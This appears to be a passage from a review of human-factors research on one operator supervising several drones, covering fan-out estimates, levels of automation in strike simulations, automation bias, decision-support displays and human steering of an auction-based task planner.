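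The largest drop came with software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected what the drones were doing at the time. Unlike the original formula, the corrected one reflected these difficulties.

These percentages are rough because only three people used each version and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Everyone had exactly four drones, so the experimenters didn't test whether people could handle the numbers the formula predicted. They describe the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

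The formula also does not count mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues report that in the experiment, management by exception did best on several measures but also led to more cases of a drone destroying a friendly target.

Another gap is the time an operator needs to regain awareness of a drone's situation after switching to it. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which drone a person was working on, but not when that person had understood its situation, so they could not separate this time from the rest of interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that the time needed to regain awareness limited fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots were.

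### When a planner assigns the vehicles

Fan-out still makes sense when the operator does several kinds of task for each vehicle. *FleetScape* (2026), for instance, averages the time people need to launch a recharged drone (about 5 seconds), take manual control (38 seconds) and change a route (51 seconds). Each drone needs one of these tasks about every 263 seconds. Together with the launch rate, these figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

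The formula also predicts that one operator can supervise more robots if they plan for themselves, because each needs less attention. *Plan or not* (2014) reports that, in a simulated search-and-rescue task, fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't.

The formula does not work when one planner divides tasks among all the vehicles, as in the four-vehicle system that Cummings and colleagues built. The operator of that system attends to tasks and schedules, and seldom to a particular vehicle. A vehicle's neglect time is hard to define in this case because the shared plan is usually what goes out of date.

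Utilization is still meaningful here, but it has to be summed over tasks. Suppose a new schedule arrives every 60 seconds and takes 15 seconds to review, which is 25% of the operator's time. If a target also needs labelling every two minutes, at 12 seconds each, that adds 10%. The total is 35% whether there are four vehicles or eight, as long as tasks arrive at the same rate. In practice, eight vehicles would probably find targets faster, so the load would grow, but it needn't double.

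Group commands have a similar effect. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots working independently, but that sharing one command among many robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator starts a search by typing one sentence and can choose between one and five drones, depending on how quickly the job must be done.

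Counting every robot that receives a single command can produce a very large fan-out, but that number is a poor measure of how well the operator is supervising them. Perkins found that group control allows larger teams but reduces the operator's ability to observe and direct individual members. In field trials of a large swarm, one person supervised 100 robots, but *GURU* (2026) reports that the operator's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

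### How well the assumptions hold

The original formula assumes that vehicles are independent and need help at a steady rate, that emergencies don't coincide, and that the operator is always alert. Experimenters can make simulated vehicles independent, but their measurements are mostly evidence against the other assumptions.

When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner of the maze, the robots got in each other's way and fan-out was low. Spreading them around the edge let them work independently but made the search less realistic. Extra robots also stop helping once there is no more work for them, even if the operator has attention to spare.

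Demand on the operator also varies. When the same researchers reduced the share of the maze filled with obstacles from 35% to 22%, the number of planning robots that people kept active rose from 5.1 to 9.1, with the same robots and controls. Cummings and Mitchell found that the number of unexpected events in a session significantly affected both queues and unnoticed waits. A capacity figure from a quiet mission may therefore be badly wrong for a busy one.

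Emergencies can coincide. In that experiment, the operators who had the most trouble built up several long queues late in the session, when a number of difficult changes needed attention at once. The corrected formula can't predict such waits, so someone has to measure them before it can include them. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four vehicles may be too low for six.

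The assumption that operators stay constantly alert has the least support, since lost awareness caused most of the waiting. Monitoring takes effort even when the operator has no problems to fix. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and passed any problems to a separate remote operator. Because the participants spent almost no time interacting with the cars, the formula would allow a very large number of them. But participants monitored best with five to seven cars, and could cope with nine for short periods.

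Supervising fewer vehicles didn't always improve supervision. People with only three cars tended to micromanage, and often requested manual control when the car didn't need it. Boredom can also be a problem at low workloads, but the fan-out formula doesn't set a minimum workload for the operator.

*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) surveyed 53 sources for Canada's defence department. It found that adding vehicles generally increased workload and reduced situation awareness, but had inconsistent effects on performance. It also stated that military forces had not yet achieved the goal of having one operator control several vehicles.

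## Experiments on operators who monitor automated missions

Capacity formulas don't account for mistakes, so researchers use simulated missions to test whether a supervisor catches a machine's errors. In the experiments below, software does most of the work and the operator watches, approves or vetoes.

### One operator, four aircraft and four versions of the software

The experiment that produced Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times also tested how much a monitoring operator should delegate. Mitchell and colleagues ran it at MIT for Boeing. Most of the 12 participants were students, but nine were Air Force officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, for an average of about 120 hours. None had operated a drone other than a hobbyist's remote-controlled plane. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions.

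Each session had 19 targets. In the slower session, seven events, such as a new target, a new threat or an aircraft failure, forced a change of plan. The faster session had 13 such events, sometimes two or three within a minute. Participants also answered typed questions from a commander, and the researchers used how quickly they replied to estimate their spare mental capacity.

The drones flew their routes unaided, but in three of the four versions they circled over a target until the operator told them to arm and fire. The operator had 10 seconds to arm and then 20 seconds to fire.

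| Version | What the software did | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Listed arrival times and deadlines as text | 1 |
| Timeline | Drew the same information as a colour-coded timeline | 2 |
| Advisory | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested which deadline to delay | 4 |
| Management by exception | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired unless the operator objected | 6 |

The researchers scored each session from 0 to 1,000, with points for destroying targets and assessing the damage, and penalties for mistakes. In the slower session, the scores for the four versions didn't differ significantly. In the faster one, management by exception scored significantly higher than the advisory version, but not significantly higher than the table or the timeline. Drones under management by exception also waited the least, although only the difference from the table met the usual standard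 of statistical significance.

### High scores and wrong strikes

The scoring helps explain how management by exception could do best on several measures yet lead to more strikes on friendly targets. The "friendly" targets were ones that an intelligence message had removed from the mission's list. If a drone destroyed one anyway, the operator lost 45 points, the value of an average legitimate target. That was about 5% of the points available for targets, so an operator could make this mistake and still score well. The researchers acknowledge that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing the right one.

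With automatic firing, a drone that arrives on time fires within its 20-second window even if the operator is busy elsewhere. But if the operator is busy when a cancellation arrives, the drone fires at a target it should have spared.

The evidence that management by exception caused more wrong strikes is weak, however. Participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in the experiment, one in the slower session and seven in the faster one. Each person nominally had three chances to make the mistake in the faster session, so they made it about one time in five. The table version, in which a person gave every order to fire, had the most wrong strikes. Management by exception had more than the timeline and advisory versions, but the differences among the four were far from significant (p = 0.878). With only three people per version, a significant difference was very unlikely. The pace of the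 session did have a significant effect.

Mitchell and colleagues give different explanations for the errors in the two versions. Users of the table coped with a heavy workload by scanning their screens in a fixed routine, as pilots learn to do. They may have followed it too automatically to take in a cancellation, and they had little time between the message and the deadline. The researchers think that under management by exception, people grew complacent and left the firing to the computer.

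The way participants used the veto partly supports the second explanation. Those working under management by exception correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. In the other eight cases they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. The researchers took this as a sign that participants understood the situation well. They also suggested that participants regarded routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, which would explain their reluctance to veto a strike. If so, adding a veto box doesn't ensure that an operator will feel responsible for weapons release.

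Users of management by exception also received the highest ratings for understanding the current situation, though not for predicting what would happen next. Observers based the ratings on four things: how often drones flew into threats and stayed there, how long they circled over targets, how many targets they missed, and how many changes of plan the operator completed. Software that fires by itself shortens the circling regardless of what the operator knows, so the ratings probably overstate how well these users understood the situation. The researchers also tested awareness with the typed questions, but the answers disagreed with the ratings and were dropped from the analysis.

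The reply times suggest that people using management by exception had no more spare capacity than people using the table, even though automatic firing left them less to do by hand. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the first group had to work harder to keep track of events because they no longer took part in them.

### How warnings of busy periods backfired

The advisory version produced the worst scores and the lowest awareness ratings in the faster session. The researchers had expected the timeline and advisory versions to give operators the best awareness, because the operators would be neither overloaded nor bored.

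In one experiment, software looked for periods when several drones were due to arm, fire or assess damage at once. It highlighted these periods on a timeline of the next 15 minutes and suggested moving a deadline. Following the suggestion removed that clash but sometimes created another. The operator had to request each delay, and approval became less likely as the deadline approached.

Participants often kept requesting the same delay until the last moment instead of giving up one target to save the next. They made the most requests with the advisory version. Some were busy with the schedule and flew drones straight through threat areas shown on the map. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed that a strike was due, but the drone was circling over the wrong target. Users of the plain timeline made some of the same mistakes, but they didn't try to optimise the whole schedule and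 their scores held up better.

In the faster session, some overloaded operators effectively abandoned a drone. One participant left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets, but he kept at least two of the others on plan. The other overloaded operators tried to keep all four drones going and missed deadlines on all of them. One of these operators did much better after he gave up on a single drone. Neglecting one vehicle may therefore be sensible, although it leaves that vehicle unsupervised.

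Mitchell and colleagues warned that the advisory version's poor result may be specific to its design. That version didn't limit how many busy periods it flagged or how far ahead, and it didn't show that distant predictions were less certain. They concluded that the plain timeline was probably the best value for its cost. The timeline never performed best overall, but it had no major weakness and tied with the advisory version for the fewest wrong strikes.

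### Consent against exception

The MIT results don't show that management by exception works better than management by consent, because the experiment didn't test consent, which is level 5 on the scale. The researchers left it out because they thought it too similar to the levels they did test. The advisory version only made suggestions, and the operator still did all the arming and firing.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements more directly in a 2002 study, which Chen and colleagues summarise. Participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception, with decision aids of varying reliability. The researchers measured how many targets each missile destroyed, how much damage the drones took, and the participants' awareness, workload and trust.

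Management by consent produced the best results overall, both in targets destroyed per missile and in drone survival. Operators' awareness was also highest under consent, followed by manual control and then management by exception. It fell in all three conditions as the number of drones rose, most steeply under manual control. Management by exception reduced workload more in complex tasks. When the aid was 95% reliable, operators working by consent had a higher workload than those working by exception because they double-checked its proposals. This checking is much of the reason for requiring an operator's consent, so the better results depend partly on the extra work.

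Two years later, Ruff and other colleagues ran a similar comparison with two or four drones. This time the software proposed new routes and identified targets, and management by consent had no significant advantage. However, participants hardly used the automation in either condition, so the result is weak evidence about which arrangement works better for people who rely on it. The researchers had expected management by exception to help under time pressure, but perceived workload rose with exception and stayed about level with consent. A countdown to an automatic action may add to the pressure on an operator who wants to check it first, though Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation in their summary.

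A survey of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter (1998) suggests why neither arrangement is always better. Most pilots preferred consent in normal conditions because it gave them more control. They preferred exception when time was short, their workload was high, or the task was very complex or not very critical. These preferences conflict for weapons release in a fast battle, which is both urgent and highly critical.

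Requiring operators to approve a plan doesn't guarantee that they check it properly either. In a later simulator study by the same researchers, pilots under time pressure often failed to spot conflicts in a plan before approving it, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

An operator should overrule a machine when their own decision is more likely to be right than the machine's. Chen and colleagues give this as a formal rule:

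intervene if P(correct), operator > P(correct), automation

It is hard to estimate how likely the aid and the operator each are to be right in a particular case. On average, an aid that is right 95% of the time deserves more confidence than an operator who is right 80% of the time. But the operator has to recognise when the aid is wrong, and can't identify those cases from its overall accuracy.

People sometimes rely too much on automation and sometimes too little. In a 2008 multitasking simulation by Manzey and colleagues, an automated aid that diagnosed faults was sometimes wrong, and about half of the participants followed an incorrect diagnosis. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In a 2007 study by Beck and colleagues, participants used an aid for detecting targets. Of those who knew that the aid performed better than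 they did, 84% still tended to underuse it, apparently because they wanted to stay in control of the decision.

The order in which information appears can affect whether people rely on automation too little or too much. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who judged a scene before seeing the machine's answer tended to stick with their own judgment, even when it was worse. When the scene and the answer appeared together, people relied too heavily on the machine. Chen and colleagues suggest that people do this to save effort, either by keeping an answer they have already given or by accepting the one on the screen. This fits older research in which people became complacent about automation only when they had several tasks, as supervisors of several vehicles nearly always do.

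The type of error also matters. People learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds for no reason, and they have to keep checking for themselves if it often fails to sound, which takes time from other work. Levinthal and Wickens (2006) tested both kinds of error with operators who searched for targets using two or four drones. At 60% reliability, frequent false alarms slowed responses more than frequent misses did. Wickens and Dixon pooled a number of studies and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid.

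### Explaining what several drones are doing

Telling operators why a machine is acting might help them judge when it is wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied such explanations for emergency-search drones in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The drones change behaviour without asking the operator, who can override their decisions. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower, and one that sees a person switches from searching to tracking.

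In an early version of the display, a large box explained each drone's action, the reasons for it and the resulting changes in flight. When 26 students tried it, 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then put a short label next to each drone, naming the event and the drone's response. They added frames from the drone's video to the detailed box and showed it only for decisions in which the software had low confidence.

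The study tested the new display with 78 paid online workers who had no drone experience and seven people who did, including pilots, developers and researchers. Everyone watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds and answered questions about them. Each online worker saw one of five videos, and the experts saw them all. In three of the videos, a drone reported something that wasn't there.

When one event occurred and was correctly reported, all the participants understood what the drone was doing and why. Understanding was much lower when two events occurred at once. With only short labels on the display, 64% of the online workers understood both events and the drones' responses to them, compared with 48% when detailed explanations were added. The extra detail seems to have made the whole situation harder to understand, but the workers were divided among five videos, so the difference is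 probably only a handful of people.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend showing at most four important pieces of information at a time and giving priority to decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. They based the limit on how many details participants could report correctly, on average, whichever video they saw.

False reports caused the most trouble. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Online workers correctly answered 23% of the questions about the state of that mission, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed a person was there. Most workers who saw the false report looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to, so many were probably trying to check the report.

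The experiment can't establish that explanations made automation bias worse, as the researchers concluded, because every video included some explanation. The two missions also differed in what the drone reported. Participants who saw the false person often complained that they couldn't make out objects in the video, so some may have believed the drone because they couldn't see well enough to disagree. The results do show that an explanation, even alongside the evidence, is not enough to make people notice a mistake the drone reports confidently.

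Alerts that called for manual control worked better. In another video, a drone had a mechanical failure and a blinking icon prompted the operator to take over. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have done so. But a drone can only issue an alert about a problem it has detected, and the drone that was following a nonexistent person had not detected its error.

Participants couldn't intervene because the missions were recordings. The experiment therefore measured whether they understood a situation, but not whether they would have intervened, or done so in time. Workload was also high for such a short task. The median rating was 66 out of 100 for the single false report and about 85 for the videos that combined a true report with a false one.

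### Quiet missions and rare errors

These experiments kept operators busy, but much of the worry about on-the-loop supervision is about missions in which nothing happens for hours. The MIT researchers had predicted that management by exception might leave operators bored and less aware of unexpected events. They concluded that everyone in their experiment had too much to do for this to happen.

The simulation ran about four times faster than real time to fit a strike that would normally last several hours into 30 minutes. Even in the slower session, the plan changed about every four minutes. At real speed, the same mission would take two hours, with about 17 minutes between changes. The faster pace removed most of the quiet time and made boredom unlikely, so the experiment could measure overload but not whether an operator still pays attention after an uneventful hour.

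Studies of crewed aircraft suggest how monitoring can fail. In one that Chen and colleagues cite, pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated system. In another, they detected about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plan. The pilots knew their equipment and had been trained to watch it, so inexperience alone can't explain these lapses.

Operators can also overlook a change while they are looking at the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) asked people to watch video from one drone and one ground robot while a map showed the targets they had already found. Target icons sometimes moved unexpectedly, and participants seldom noticed, particularly when the ground robot had just stopped and its status bar was flashing. A display that draws attention to one vehicle can therefore cause operators to miss a change elsewhere.

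Adding vehicles affects monitoring before it affects the main task. Galster and colleagues (2006) gave operators four, six or eight drones and asked them to choose which targets to deal with first. The operators did this well at every number, with only a slight decline, but did much worse on a separate monitoring task when they had eight drones. Measuring only target selection could have suggested that they were managing eight comfortably. Their perceived workload depended more on the number of targets than on the number of drones.

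The 2025 experiment with simulated self-driving cars, described earlier, supports the older warning that too little work can be a problem as well as too much. But supervising road traffic differs from supervising a long military patrol, where the operator may have only a few vehicles and little to respond to.

Errors were also far more common in the simulations than they should be in service. In one hour, the MIT participants received up to five orders to cancel a strike. A decision aid that is 95% reliable gives one wrong answer in 20. Three of the five emergency-search videos contained a false report. Experimenters need frequent errors because a study with one mistake every few months would take too long. But Chen and colleagues report that people become more complacent as an aid becomes more reliable, because they think it is less likely to mislead them. The laboratory figures may therefore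 underestimate how often an operator would miss a rare failure.

Results might differ for trained operators facing real consequences. Mitchell and colleagues say that their participants were not experts and that more practice might change the results considerably, especially the time lost to poor awareness. The participants were also competing for a $50 prize, and nobody was hurt when a drone struck the wrong target. Military operators would have stronger reasons to check each strike, but they might have to keep checking for months while the software made no mistakes.

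## Experiments on operators who steer an automated planner

Unlike an operator who only monitors, one who steers a planner can improve the results of a correctly working machine by giving it information or priorities it lacks. Cummings and colleagues tested whether operators do this with their four-vehicle system, in what they call a "human-on-the-loop experiment". They report that operators improved performance by up to 50%, but this figure depends heavily on which operators they counted and the comparison they used.

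### How the vehicles divide the tasks

The onboard planners use an auction called the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which has no auctioneer. Each vehicle picks the tasks that would add the most points to its own plan and bids those points. Neighbouring vehicles then compare bids, and the vehicles repeat both steps until no two of them claim the same task.

Suppose two drones patrol a straight coastline. Drone 1 is at kilometre 4 and Drone 2 is at kilometre 7. Task A is at kilometre 0, task B at kilometre 6 and task C at kilometre 9. Each task earns 10 points, minus one for every kilometre the drone has flown by the time it arrives, but never less than zero.

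Drone 1 picks B first, because B is only 2 kilometres away and earns 8 points. It can then fly 3 kilometres to C, which adds 5 points. After that it would reach A too late to earn anything, so it doesn't bid on A. Drone 2 also picks B first, for 9 points, and then C, for 6, and it too would reach A too late.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, first round | No bid | 8 | 5 |
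| Drone 2, first round | No bid | 9 | 6 |
| Drone 1, second round | 6 | Can't beat 9 | Can't beat 6 |
| Winner | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 2 |

Drone 2 wins B and C, which leaves Drone 1 without a task. In the second round, Drone 1 is free to fly straight to A, which is 4 kilometres away and now earns 6 points. Drone 2 has no bid on A, so the auction ends. The two plans together score 21 points, the best possible total for these three tasks. If the auction had stopped after one round, neither drone would have gone to A.

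The vehicles only need to know each other's bids to divide the tasks, not each other's positions or routes. Cummings and colleagues note that the auction will end without conflicts if every vehicle can communicate with every other, directly or through its neighbours.

The planner is weaker at searching. The number of possible search paths grows exponentially with their length, so in this experiment the software planned only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle could keep searching nearby and never reach a more promising area further away.

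### How the operator steers

The operator can correct this short-sightedness by adding a search task in a neglected part of the map, with a priority and a time window. The operator also sets a high, medium or low priority for each target when labelling it, but can't assign a task to a particular vehicle. This restriction keeps the workload down, but it means the operator can move a vehicle only by changing the list of tasks.

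When the operator drags a task into the working schedule, a copy of the planner at the ground station tests whether the vehicles could fit it in, without sending the vehicles anything. The screen shows the current, proposed and working schedules as three shapes that fill with colour to show the area each schedule would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it includes. The operator can then compare the schedules without reading lists of times.

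A graph on the main screen also compares the mission's expected and actual performance, both calculated with the planner's scoring formula. The graph can therefore show the operator that a plan is going badly by that formula, but not that the formula has left something out.

Every new plan and every weapon release needed the operator's approval. If the operator ignored a proposal, the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan, so later definitions could class this operator as either in the loop or on the loop.

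### The experiment and its results

Thirty-one people trained for about half an hour and then supervised the vehicles in three 10-minute sessions. A flashing button and a sound prompted them to look at a new plan every 30 seconds in one session, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third. The planner could usually find a better plan about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held it back until the next prompt. They acknowledge that a real planner probably wouldn't prompt so regularly. A command centre also used a chat window to give participants permission to fire, change the priority of targets and ask for updates.

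For comparison, one person played a "perfectly obedient" operator in 27 further sessions, nine at each interval, to show what the planner would achieve without human intervention. This person opened every proposed plan when prompted and accepted it unchanged, usually in less than half a second, and never added a search task without being asked.

Cummings and colleagues compared these sessions with those of only nine of the 31 participants. These nine, whom they call collaborators, generally looked at new plans when prompted, as instructed, and changed about 30% of the proposed plans.

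| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more; no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Time targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

With prompts every 120 seconds, the collaborators found more targets than the obedient operator while searching about as much of the map, which suggests that their advantage didn't come only from covering more ground. The researchers think the collaborators were better at judging where to look and when to return to an area that the vehicles had already searched.

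Tracking left less room for improvement, since the planner tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time. It used each target's speed and the uncertainty about its position to calculate when a vehicle had to return to it. People can't do this quickly for several targets at once, so operators could only help indirectly, for example by finding a target that the vehicles had lost.

Changing the plans didn't lead to more strikes on hostile targets, probably because the software needed no help to keep the armed drone near a hostile target. This doesn't show that human judgment adds nothing to decisions about firing, because the system required a person to approve each launch in both sets of sessions.

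The collaborators were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% ceiling discussed earlier. The 44% doesn't include the time they spent monitoring.

### Who the 50% figure describes

The 50% figure is the largest gap at any of the three intervals, and it applies only to the nine collaborators among the 31 participants. The other 22 either largely ignored the planner's prompts or followed them only some of the time. Cummings and colleagues say the collaborators performed significantly better than these 22, but they don't compare the 22 with the obedient operator, so their figures can't show whether a typical participant did better or worse than the planner would have done alone.

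A 50% gain for nine people would be an average gain of about 15% for all 31 if the other 22 had found exactly as many targets as the obedient operator. If the 22 had found about 20% fewer, the average gain would disappear.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, report that people who ignored the planner's prompts and demanded rapid new plans of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from performing at their best. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards drones. People who had played video games tended to work with the planner more and got better results.

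The researchers sorted participants by how they behaved, not directly by their scores, so they didn't just pick the nine best results. But they sorted them after the experiment, and they justified excluding everyone else by citing the collaborators' better performance. It is also unclear whether following the prompts caused the better performance. A person who is coping well has more time to look at new plans, so following the prompts could partly be a sign of skill. To separate the effect of following the prompts from that of skill, researchers would have to train a random half of the participants to work with the planner and then report everyone's results.

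The obedient operator is also an imperfect stand-in for an unaided planner. In those sessions, the area searched rose steadily as the prompts became less frequent, probably because the vehicles searched when they had no other tasks. When the operator approved new plans less often, new tracking and attack tasks had to wait, so the vehicles had more time to search. At 30 seconds, the planner was therefore replanning too often for the best search results, and some of the collaborators' advantage in area searched may come from this. The researchers found no sign that the planner had reached its best rate even at 120 seconds.

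The collaborators edited plans and added search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. This is a more serious problem than having one person do all 27 comparison sessions, because accepting every plan takes no judgment and another obedient person would probably have had similar results. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain required a person. Software that regularly sent a vehicle to the largest unsearched area might have found some of the same targets, and a third set of sessions could have tested this.

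The simulated world was also simple. Targets moved along fixed paths and didn't try to hide from the vehicles, and the planner always knew each vehicle's position, condition and capabilities. The researchers describe the conditions as narrow. Their results are good evidence that some people can help a short-sighted planner to search, but they can't be used to predict how much a newly trained military operator would add.

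### How often to prompt the operator

The planner offers a new plan whenever it finds a better one, but each offer takes some of the operator's attention. Cummings and colleagues note that such software counts even a 1% improvement as better, while the people running the mission may think the current plan is good enough. A designer therefore has to decide how much better a new plan must be before the planner offers it, and how often to interrupt the operator.

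Across all participants, frequent prompts to replan increased workload and reduced performance. Among the nine collaborators, workload didn't differ significantly between the three prompt intervals, perhaps because these were the people who coped best. They still searched less of the map and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds.

One solution is to let operators choose how often the system prompts them. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial that could set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. They tested it with 29 people who had already practised on the system without the dial. Each person supervised three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

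Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions. They were most likely to use it when the prompts initially came every 120 seconds, and they generally made the prompts more frequent, possibly because they were bored. But the starting interval had a lasting influence.

| Starting interval | Participants who changed it, out of 29 | Median interval during the session |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17 | 30 seconds |
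| 45 seconds | 16 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 21 | 93 seconds |

The medians leave out the few sessions in which someone switched the prompts off. In sessions where people used the dial, they changed it 2.4 times on average. Whoever chooses the default setting may therefore influence how often the planner prompts operators, even if operators can change the setting.

In sessions that started with prompts every 30 seconds, the vehicles found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time. They destroyed more hostile targets in sessions that started at 45 seconds than in any others. The researchers conclude that starting with prompts that are too frequent can reduce performance, even if the operator can then slow them down.

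It isn't clear why. The starting interval made no significant difference to how often, on average, people opened a new plan. The interval they chose during the session didn't correlate significantly with any measure of performance either. The alerts themselves may have distracted people, or the first few minutes may have mattered most, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

The main argument for the dial is that it let operators regulate their own workload. In the earlier experiment with fixed prompts, frequent prompts had made people busier. With the dial, the researchers found no significant difference between the three starting intervals in how busy participants were or felt. Their conclusion is plausible, but it relies on a comparison with that earlier experiment, which used shorter sessions, and in more than a third of the new sessions nobody touched the dial. Having the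 dial didn't improve overall performance.

### Changing the objective function during a mission

Adding a search task changes what the planner has to do, but not how it scores one plan against another, which frustrated some participants. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of the people in the earlier replanning experiment expressed frustration with the planner. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and several wanted to be able to change how it worked.

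Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested whether this would help. The original objective function favoured plans that included more tasks, especially high-priority ones, and that got vehicles to them quickly. The new version could score a plan on five things:

- how much area the vehicles would cover
- how many of the operator's own search tasks they would do
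- how many known targets they would track
- how many hostile targets they would destroy
- how much fuel they would save

The operator could switch each of these on or off, which set its weight to 1 or 0.05. Destroying hostile targets instead had a weight of zero when off, so that the planner wouldn't schedule an attack unless the operator had asked for one.

The weights change the planner's choice, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the planner multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Plan X scores 0.8 for area and 0.2 for tracking, and Plan Y scores 0.4 for area and 0.8 for tracking.

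| What the operator switches on | Plan X | Plan Y | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.81 | 0.44 | X |
| Tracking only | 0.24 | 0.82 | Y |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.20 | Y |

Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. One group used the original, fixed objective function. Another could choose only one of the five priorities at a time, and the last could choose any combination. Everyone supervised two 20-minute missions under rules of engagement, which set out what the operator should do and when firing is allowed. The rules stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. At first, for example, participants had to search as much area as possible and destroy nothing. They could attack hostile targets only in the second half.

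The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it found no improvement close to the 50% in the earlier experiment. The two results are compatible because even the group with the fixed objective function could edit plans and add search tasks, so this experiment measured only the effect of the extra control.

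The extra control seemed to help people keep track of the mission. Participants who could tick any combination answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one priority. Both groups were better at relabelling unknown targets after receiving new intelligence than the group with the fixed objective function. At some points they also replied to messages faster, which suggests the extra control didn't overload them.

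Choosing one priority at a time helped when the mission had one clear aim. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching came first, the operators who worked this way found more targets than either of the other groups. But most of the mission had several aims, so they had to keep switching between them. They changed the objective function about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for operators who could tick several boxes.

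Three people in the same group, and nobody in the other two, also destroyed a hostile target while the rules prohibited it. The researchers suggest that all the switching made errors more likely, though elsewhere they say that inexperience, poor training or the design could be the cause. Chance could also explain the pattern, since three such mistakes spread at random among the 30 participants would all fall in the same group about 9% of the time.

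These violations show a risk of relying on operator approval as a safeguard. In this version of the system, the armed drone attacked only if the operator had made destroying hostile targets the priority, and it fired only after the operator approved the launch. Each of the three people apparently took both steps despite an instruction not to destroy anything.

Participants who could tick any combination rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their missions went no better overall. In a smaller study by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues summarise, six people planned drone missions in advance, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. They preferred the screen that gave them the most control over the objective function, but they produced the best plans, judged by mission time and the value of targets, when they couldn't change it. In interviews they said they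 had also considered other factors, such as risk. Their plans may therefore have been better than those two measures suggested, if the other factors deserved the weight they gave them.

More control didn't make the planner easy to understand. Groups with and without the new controls were about equally satisfied with its plans. One participant who could tick any combination of options wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Others complained that vehicles sat idle while tasks went unassigned. There may have been good reasons for this, such as fuel or timing, but participants had only 45 minutes to learn the system and knew little about how it worked. The researchers expect real operators to be in a similar position.

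Only one of the 30 participants had served in the military. Clare and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with the same system found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience. This is somewhat reassuring about the use of students, but it doesn't show how professional drone crews would perform.

### Mixed-initiative planning

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer both contribute to making and analysing a plan, as in the four-vehicle system. The approach is also used outside drone control, where results likewise depend on the person as well as the software. When Scott and colleagues asked people to guide a vehicle-routing algorithm, the guidance improved the solutions, but some people were much better at it than others. This fits the division between the nine collaborators and everyone else.

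Howe and colleagues built a scheduler of this kind for the US Air Force's satellite control network, which often receives more requests than it can meet. The software recommended a schedule even when none could satisfy every constraint. The user could then choose which constraints to break, correct mistakes and fit in emergency requests. Howe and colleagues argued that designers would struggle to write all of a person's aims into an objective function in advance, partly because people don't combine them by simple addition. If so, letting an operator adjust a few weights will be of limited help.

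An operator can also direct a planner by choosing from ready-made tactics. Miller and colleagues' Playbook system grouped tasks that drones often perform into "plays". The operator picks a play, and the software works out the details. Playbook worked in an experiment, but Clare and colleagues thought a fixed set of plays might be too limited for a mission that changes unexpectedly. An advantage of plays is that the operator can practise them beforehand and learn what the vehicles will do.

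*The MMP*, by Strenzke and Schulte in Germany, describes a Mixed-initiative Mission Planner for one person who directs several aircraft. It plans missions during flight, when time is short, and works alongside an assistant system that supports the operator. The planner's designers wanted both the operator and the software to be able to initiate changes to the plan, so the software doesn't have to wait for the operator to notice a problem.

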